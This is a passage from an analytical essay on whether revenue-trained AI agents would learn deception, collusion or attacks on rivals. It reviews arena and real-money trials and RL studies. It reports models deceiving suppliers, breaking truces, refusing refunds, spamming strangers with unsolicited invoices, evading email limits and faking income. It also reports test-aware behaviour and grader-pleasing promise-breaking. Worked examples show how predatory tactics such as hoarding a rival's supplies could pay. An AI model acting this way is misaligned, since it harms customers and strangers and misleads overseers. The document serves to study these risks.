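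The false quote cut the price of a can of soda by about a quarter, from $1.35 to $1.00. Refusing refunds saved much less. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded its customers $8.54 over six arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If both figures cover all six games, the difference is about $108 per game, or roughly 1 per cent of what Opus 5 made in a year on its own.

A fair test of the effect of lying would run the same model many times, with and without an instruction forbidding false statements to suppliers, and compare the balances. Comparing different models cannot separate that effect from differences in business skill.

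### Few games and no referee

Each of these arena comparisons is based on four to six games. Even the solo averages are imprecise, and Opus 5's margin of error of ±$2,094 is wide enough to include the averages of Opus 4.7, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. The 11 broken truces come from only six games against the same two rivals, so they are better evidence about that matchup than about how Opus 5 would treat partners in general.

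Agents in the arena can report one another to the management, but every report gets the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing happens. GPT-5.6 Sol's complaints about Opus 5 therefore had no effect. Agents that break the rules are not fined or taken to court, though rivals may stop trusting them.

The lack of enforcement probably matters a great deal for some models. When Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, it usually seemed to be avoiding a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons. A model that is avoiding penalties should collude more once it learns that nobody enforces the rules, and less if the management sometimes suspends an offender. To test this, the management would only need to act on some of the reports. The current arena resembles a market without an antitrust authority, so its results may overstate how often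 the same models would collude in a market that has one.

Many of the models also realize the business is not real, which can make them behave better or worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it thought the simulation might punish it.

According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from the paper about it, including how the simulation calculates demand. The model became suspicious of almost everything, taking a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and finished 12th. Its result is a poor measure of how well it would run a real shop, and its conduct may not reliably show how it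 would treat real people.

### Businesses with real money

Trials with real money remove some of that doubt. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines that the company put agents in charge of, with more than $14,000 in sales. The machines were in the offices of AI and related companies, so the agents had customers nearby from the start. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines for a fee.

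Agents that had to find their own customers did far worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models received $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account and a way to take payments. Each was told to "Make as much money as you can, starting now." After 72 hours, their only income was $5 that one agent had paid itself. They had spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running the models cost about $2,800 more. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

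Two of the agents sent strangers a total of $12,431 in invoices for work that nobody had ordered. One of them, Qwen 3.8, had set up a service that checked public software projects for problems, and emailed free reports to the owners until its email providers blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers itself, and sent 50 invoices for $49 to $599 each. In its reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that sending one was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run when recipients complained about spam, and voided all the invoices.

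Grok 4.5 also used invoices to get around an email limit, though for only $81. It had collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and advertised a résumé service to them. One recipient complained publicly about getting roughly three messages a day.

The agents harmed strangers by filling their inboxes, but none of this was aggression toward a rival. Like a fishery, an inbox can be overused, because anyone can send a message and each unwanted one makes the owner less likely to read the next. Email providers limit sending partly for that reason, and both agents tried to get around the limit. Neither had instructions to deceive people.

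Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, set stricter rules that banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, and all fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
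|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It paid only $65 per business for advertising and sold nothing. A ranking by profit over three days favors an agent that does very little, so it is very weak evidence of which model would run the best business over a year.

These trials also gave the agents little chance to fight over customers. The fifteen businesses made 12 sales in total, and each had its own website rather than a machine beside a rival's. An agent with no regular buyers gains nothing by attacking a competitor, cutting off its supplies or agreeing on prices with it. Testing for this behavior with real money would require agents that already have customers and sell similar goods to the same people.

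## Whether the results carry over to agents trained on revenue

A developer could train a language-model agent by reinforcement learning on the money it brings in. The argument that such an agent would learn to attack its rivals, as agents did in the apple games, needs four premises:

1. Competition for revenue has the payoffs of Gathering, so an agent earns more when a rival is absent.
2. The agent has a commercial counterpart of the beam, and using it costs less than it brings in.
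3. Training on revenue leads the agent to try such attacks and then to repeat them.
4. The agent keeps attacking when it meets new rivals in new markets.

An argument that depends on four plausible premises can still be doubtful. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent.

### Does a rival's absence raise income?

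Firms that sell close substitutes are in much the same position as two agents sharing a patch of apples. *Algorithmic Predation* contains an exact rule for what a firm gains when a rival leaves. A firm's demand, D, is the price at which it would sell nothing, and its number of customers corresponds to the area under its demand curve, D²/2. When a firm leaves, the survivors divide its area in proportion to their own demand. With two equal survivors, each ends up with

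new D = √(D² + ½ × D_exit²)

For example, if each surviving firm has a demand of 1.1 and the departing firm has 0.7, each survivor's demand rises to 1.21. A survivor with a unit cost of 0.51 could then earn up to 0.121 in a single round, 39 per cent more than the previous maximum of 0.087, without improving its product or lowering its costs.

But trade creates value, unlike picking apples, and a rival can also be a supplier, a partner or an attraction for customers. Suppose one food stall draws 100 customers a day. If two stalls side by side draw 150 in total, each serves 75, and either would gain 25 if the other left. If they draw 240, each serves 120 and would lose 20 if the other left. The second case resembles Wolfpack, where a wolf earns more when its partner is present.

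Leibo and colleagues consider the choice between a Gathering-like and a Wolfpack-like model critical, because larger networks led to more attacks in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack. Someone who assumes that a market resembles Gathering could therefore wrongly predict that a more capable agent will be more aggressive.

This objection limits the premise to certain markets but doesn't refute it. Two stalls that together draw 150 customers create more value than a single stall that draws 100, but each owner would still be better off without the other. A learning agent responds to how its own reward changes when a particular rival is missing. A developer could estimate this change by comparing the agent's sales on days when that rival happens to be out of stock with its sales on other days.

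### What could serve as a beam

A sales agent might cut its prices, outbid a rival for advertising space, report the rival's listings to the hosting platform, or buy up the rival's supplies. The table pairs each quantity that governed attacks in Gathering with its nearest business equivalent.

| In Gathering | In business | An attack pays more if |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an apple returns | Time until new demand appears | One seller could serve most of the demand |
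| Time a rival stays out of play | Time a rival needs to recover its stock, cash or reputation | Recovery is slow |
| Steps spent aiming | Money and effort spent on the attack | The attack is cheap |
| Discount factor | How far ahead the agent plans | The agent plans further ahead |

Gathering had no direct charge for firing and no penalty for a hit. A business attack can have both, so the condition for a profitable attack needs two more terms:

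T × (r′ − r) > k × r + C + q × F

As before, T is the time the rival is away, r and r′ are the attacker's income per day with and without the rival, and k is the number of days of income the attacker gives up. C is the cash cost of the attack, and q is the probability of a penalty of size F.

Suppose a seller makes $500 a day and would make $800 without its rival. An attack costs $3,000 in cash and takes four days, during which the seller earns nothing. If the rival needs 30 days to recover, the attacker gains $9,000 at a total cost of $5,000, including the lost earnings. A 5 per cent risk of a $50,000 penalty adds $2,500 to the expected cost, which still leaves a profit, but at a 10 per cent risk the attack loses $1,000 on average.

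A law can influence what an agent learns from its reward only if breaking the law sometimes lowers that reward. In a training simulation without courts or platform bans, q is zero, however strict the real law is. The designers also decide whether the cost of the attack counts. If they reward the agent on profit, C reduces its reward by the full amount. If they reward it on sales revenue, selling at a loss or filling a warehouse with unneeded parts doesn't reduce its reward unless it runs out of money.

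The discount factor is harder to translate, because a step in Gathering takes an instant and a step in business may be a day. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 per step. If a step is a day, such an agent looks about 100 days ahead. An attack that costs $10,000 today and brings in $500 a day for 180 days, starting in 60 days, is worth about $22,900 to it before the cost. At 0.95, the same income is worth only about $460. If each training episode covers 30 days, the agent never receives the income that would make this attack worthwhile, whatever its discount factor.

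Most markets also have more than two sellers, so an attacker has to share its gains with the others. If two sellers take $900 a day each and one disappears for 30 days, the other can gain up to $27,000. If there are ten such sellers and one disappears, the remaining nine gain about $3,000 each, although only one of them paid for the attack. The twelve agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard learned to tag even though they shared the gain, but they gave up very little by tagging.

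Economists disagree about whether predation is profitable, and their dispute is largely about T. *Algorithmic Predation* cites DiLorenzo (1992), who accepts that a firm may price its competitors out of the market but sees no evidence that it could raise its prices afterwards. It also cites the opposite view, that predatory pricing is a real problem and the courts are too skeptical of it.

The second premise is therefore most plausible where a few sellers compete, rivals recover slowly and attacks are cheap. An agent has little reason to attack any one rival in a market with dozens of sellers and easy entry.

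### What models learned from winning sales

The closest experiment to training on revenue supports a worry about deception more than one about aggression. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches that beat a competing pitch. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product from its description on Amazon.
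2. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on both pitches and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model to produce the winning pitch and the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.
4. They tested the model on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked its pitches for claims that the product descriptions did not support.

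The table compares each trained model with its untrained original. The first column gives the share of head-to-head contests that the trained model won.

| Model and training | Contests won | Pitches with misrepresentation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
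| Llama, with text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of, while the model trained with text feedback said it was silicone, though the description did not say so. The models did this despite being instructed to stay truthful.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points when trained only on winning pitches, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise followed training with text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. That rise comes entirely from one of the checker's three runs. In the other two, the checker found the same rate, 2.54 per cent, before and after training.

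A second set of simulated customers, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, provides better evidence. After training with text feedback, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent, with an increase in all three runs. Its share of contests won rose by seven percentage points. This training therefore probably increases misrepresentation, but by at most about one pitch in a hundred.

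El and Zou also found more disinformation when they trained models to win votes or attention, though less consistently. On social media, disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen with the first audience but fell by 29 per cent for Llama. With the second audience, the average change in election disinformation was zero.

People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). Very little of that appeal can have come from lying. The checker flagged only 0.3 percentage points more pitches after training, so even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 0.3 points of the model's 5.9-point gain with the simulated customers. The model mostly learned to write more persuasively, though it also made slightly more false claims.

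Reinforcement learning can spread a behavior in this way without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions. The researchers rewarded actions for their quality, labeled some as having an unrelated trait, and changed only how the trait was distributed among the actions. The trait became more common when good actions tended to have it, and rarer when bad ones did.

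El and Zou's experiment leaves a large gap in the argument that these results carry over to agents trained on revenue. A false claim is part of the sales pitch, and the model gets immediate feedback on whether the pitch won. The models could not harm competitors, and their choices did not affect later sales. El and Zou also point out that real customers, unlike the simulated ones, can check facts and punish a seller that makes things up.

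### Agents learn from what they try

An agent can't learn that attacking increases its reward if it never attacks. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about language models in general, arguing that exploration determines which behaviors training can reward or penalize.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how a language model was trained, puts the idea into an equation. In each batch of training, the push towards a behavior is

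κη × π × Ā

where π is how often the behavior occurs, Ā is its average advantage in reward over the alternatives, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Leaving out the constant, a false claim that appears in 2 per cent of pitches and has an advantage of 0.5 gets a push of 0.01. An attack that appears in 0.1 per cent of episodes gets half as much, even if its advantage is ten times larger. An attack that never appears gets none.

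A related equation from the same report uses the spread of rewards among a model's answers to predict how much reward the model gains in training. The researchers fitted the equation's constant on one run and compared its predictions with the results of 318 runs. The correlation was 0.79, so the concern has empirical support.

Tran and Yu's pricing agents hardly ever tried a price war and never learned to use one without help. An attack on a competitor may be even harder to learn if its benefits arrive weeks later, mixed with the effects of everything else the agent did in the meantime.

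However, a language model does not need random exploration to discover an attack. The vending-machine agents threatened price wars and planned to make rivals depend on them, without any training on revenue in that game. A model with such ideas already has a π above zero, and a reward for revenue could make them more common.

### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its training rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model would follow its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, when the grader rewarded something other than what the developer wanted.

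The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, because stating in a prompt what the grader rewarded might have made the model suspect a test. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

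| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise if the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend in aggregate across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

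If revenue training taught agents to ask what would raise their recorded revenue, the shortage of attempts would matter less. Such an agent could think of buying out a supplier in a market where it had never tried that. It could also fake the record. One agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial reported $5 of income that it had paid itself. The same habit can also produce restraint, since the later o3 version broke few promises when it believed honesty earned the reward. A revenue-trained agent with this habit would probably avoid attacks that it expected its grader to penalize.

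Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring what makes traits spread in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, over more specific tricks. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, because reward-seeking in that model can start out rarer than competing strategies and still prevail if the training is diverse enough.

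As a simplified example, suppose that each of N environments has its own profitable trick, which the model tries in 1 per cent of its attempts there. The model thinks about the grader in only 0.01 per cent of attempts, but it does so in every environment and with the same advantage as the tricks. If training is divided equally among the environments, each trick is reinforced in proportion to 0.01/N, and thinking about the grader in proportion to 0.0001. Thinking about the grader therefore grows faster than any single trick once there are more than 100 environments. Training one agent on hundreds of different businesses may thus produce a different kind of agent from training it on a single shop.

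The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. The o3 results come from a single training run at one company. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce them with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach models to please their graders, but it does not always do so, and neither experiment involved a market.

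### New rivals and new markets

An attack learned in training would matter much less if it disappeared when the agent faced new opponents. Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022) found that pricing algorithms that had learned to collude stopped doing so when paired with unfamiliar rivals. Collusion is especially fragile because each firm's high price depends on how the other will respond. Undercutting a weaker firm or buying up its supplies doesn't require that firm's cooperation, so an attack might carry over more easily than collusion.

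Tran and Yu tested another kind of change by multiplying all costs and prices by ten. This is like changing the currency, so a seller that understood its market would multiply its own price by ten as well. The table gives approximate prices for one training run of each kind, calculated from the price index Tran and Yu report.

| Rival during training | Price at the original scale | Price at ten times the scale |
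|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 10.5 |
| One that copies prices | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| One that cheats | 2.00 | 18.5 |
| *Competitive price, for comparison* | 1.47 | 14.7 |

The agent trained against its own copy still added half a unit to its cost, which had been a competitive price before but was now barely above cost. The agents trained against rivals that copied prices or cheated kept their prices well above the competitive level. Whether conduct carries over thus depends on whether the agent learned a fixed markup of 0.50, which is useless in a market with different prices, or a rule such as "charge what my rival charges", which works at any scale.

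The price wars that Tran and Yu forced into training also carried over poorly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied generalisation more broadly, using more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as one influence on how agents behave in those environments. For instance, an agent that learned to cut prices whenever a rival's stock runs low might continue these attacks in a market where they don't increase its revenue.

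### Would earlier safety training prevent it?

The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested had not gone through the safety training that commercial models receive before deployment, which is a good reason not to apply the 87 per cent figure to a released product. Safety training can greatly change particular kinds of conduct. It may explain why Claude Opus 5.5 rejected cartels in the vending-machine games when its predecessor had not, though Opus 5.5 still deceived its suppliers.

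Højmark and colleagues caution that if a model is trying to please its grader, training it against bad conduct may teach it only what graders reward in certain situations. It would then behave well wherever it expected to be graded on good behavior. They cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

Revenue training could weaken the effects of earlier safety training. This may have happened in El and Zou's experiment, where a model that its developer had already tuned to be a helpful assistant made more false claims after further training, though more than 96 per cent of its pitches still passed the check. A developer can also include penalties for misconduct in the revenue training. The Beam researchers report that changes to the reward accurately predicted how far misbehavior fell, but penalties work only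 for misconduct that the reward can detect.

### Incentives and habits

Researchers disagree about how well an agent's incentives predict its behavior. El and Zou give incentives great weight, describing a "race to the bottom" in which competition for customers steadily erodes a model's alignment with human values. They call for stronger governance and better incentives. *Algorithmic Predation* treats predatory pricing as a rational equilibrium strategy, so firms that learn well should find it under the right market conditions.

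Tran and Yu put more emphasis on how agents learn, concluding that small models learn what their training rivals reward, "but only what they readily try". Leibo and colleagues likewise meant Gathering as a study of how certain learners behave under certain rules, and a different learner could behave differently under the same rules.

Apollo Research criticizes the discussion of why traits spread for relying mostly on qualitative arguments, and proposes measuring the pressures instead. The Beam equation suggests how explanations based on incentives and on habits fit together. Incentives determine the advantage of an attack, Ā, and an agent's existing habits determine how often it tries one, π. The push towards attacking is the product of the two, so there is no push if either the incentive or the habit is missing.

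### A seller that could buy up its rival's parts

A made-up case shows how the four premises work together. Two firms sell similar security cameras for $150 each, at a profit of $50. Every camera needs a certain chip, and the only supplier has 1,000 a month at $20 each. Each firm normally uses 400 a month. One firm's sales agent also orders the firm's parts, and it could buy all 1,000 chips, leaving the other firm with none.

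Suppose that when the rival has nothing to sell, half of its 400 customers buy from the agent and half buy nothing. The agent sells 200 extra cameras and gains $10,000. It also has 400 chips left over, which cost $8,000. If these are worthless by the next month, the attack nets $2,000. Only these 400 chips count as hoarded in the strict sense, since the agent used the rest. The table shows how changing one detail affects the result.

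| Situation | Change in the month's profit |
|---|---|
| As described | +$2,000 |
| The agent can resell the spare chips for what it paid | +$10,000 |
| The supplier raises its price to $25 when it sees the large order | −$3,000 |
| The agent has a 5 per cent risk of a $100,000 penalty | −$3,000 on average |
| The rival has a month's chips in stock | −$12,000 |

The first premise holds here because the rival's shortage sends customers to the agent. That premise would be less clear if the rival also bought cameras or parts from the agent's firm. The second premise depends on the details, as the table shows, and on the reward. In every row except the last, the agent's sales revenue rises by $30,000. An agent rewarded on revenue would therefore favor the attack even in the two rows where the attack reduces average profit.

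The agent might discover the attack by accident during training. Language models that manage supply chains sometimes order far too much after a shortage. Here, that mistake would leave the rival without chips and bring the agent extra customers. But an agent rewarded on profit would have trouble noticing a gain of $2,000 if its monthly profit varies by about $4,000. It would need roughly 16 such orders before the average gain was twice its margin of error. If one in every 1,000 monthly orders were this large, that would take about 16,000 simulated months. An agent rewarded on revenue would notice the $30,000 gain in revenue much more easily.

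A well-stocked rival makes the attack harder to learn. If the rival has two months of chips in reserve, the agent loses $12,000 in each of the first two months and then gains $2,000 a month, so it needs another year to break even. In six-month training episodes, the attack would always end in a net loss for an agent rewarded on profit. A capable language model might work out the plan from the supplier's stock figures without trying it first.

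Safety training might not stop an agent from hoarding chips. A large order looks like part of the agent's job and contains no false statement for a checker to flag, whereas a cartel requires a message to a competitor, which a model can recognize as price fixing.

Whether the conduct would persist depends on what the agent has learned. It may have learned to always order 1,000 chips, or to order enough to leave its rival short. Researchers could tell these apart by raising the supplier's stock to 3,000. An agent that had learned the fixed amount would still order 1,000, leaving its rival plenty and wasting $12,000 on 600 chips it doesn't need. An agent that had learned to leave its rival short would either order far more or, if it was rewarded on profit, stop trying because it had become too expensive.
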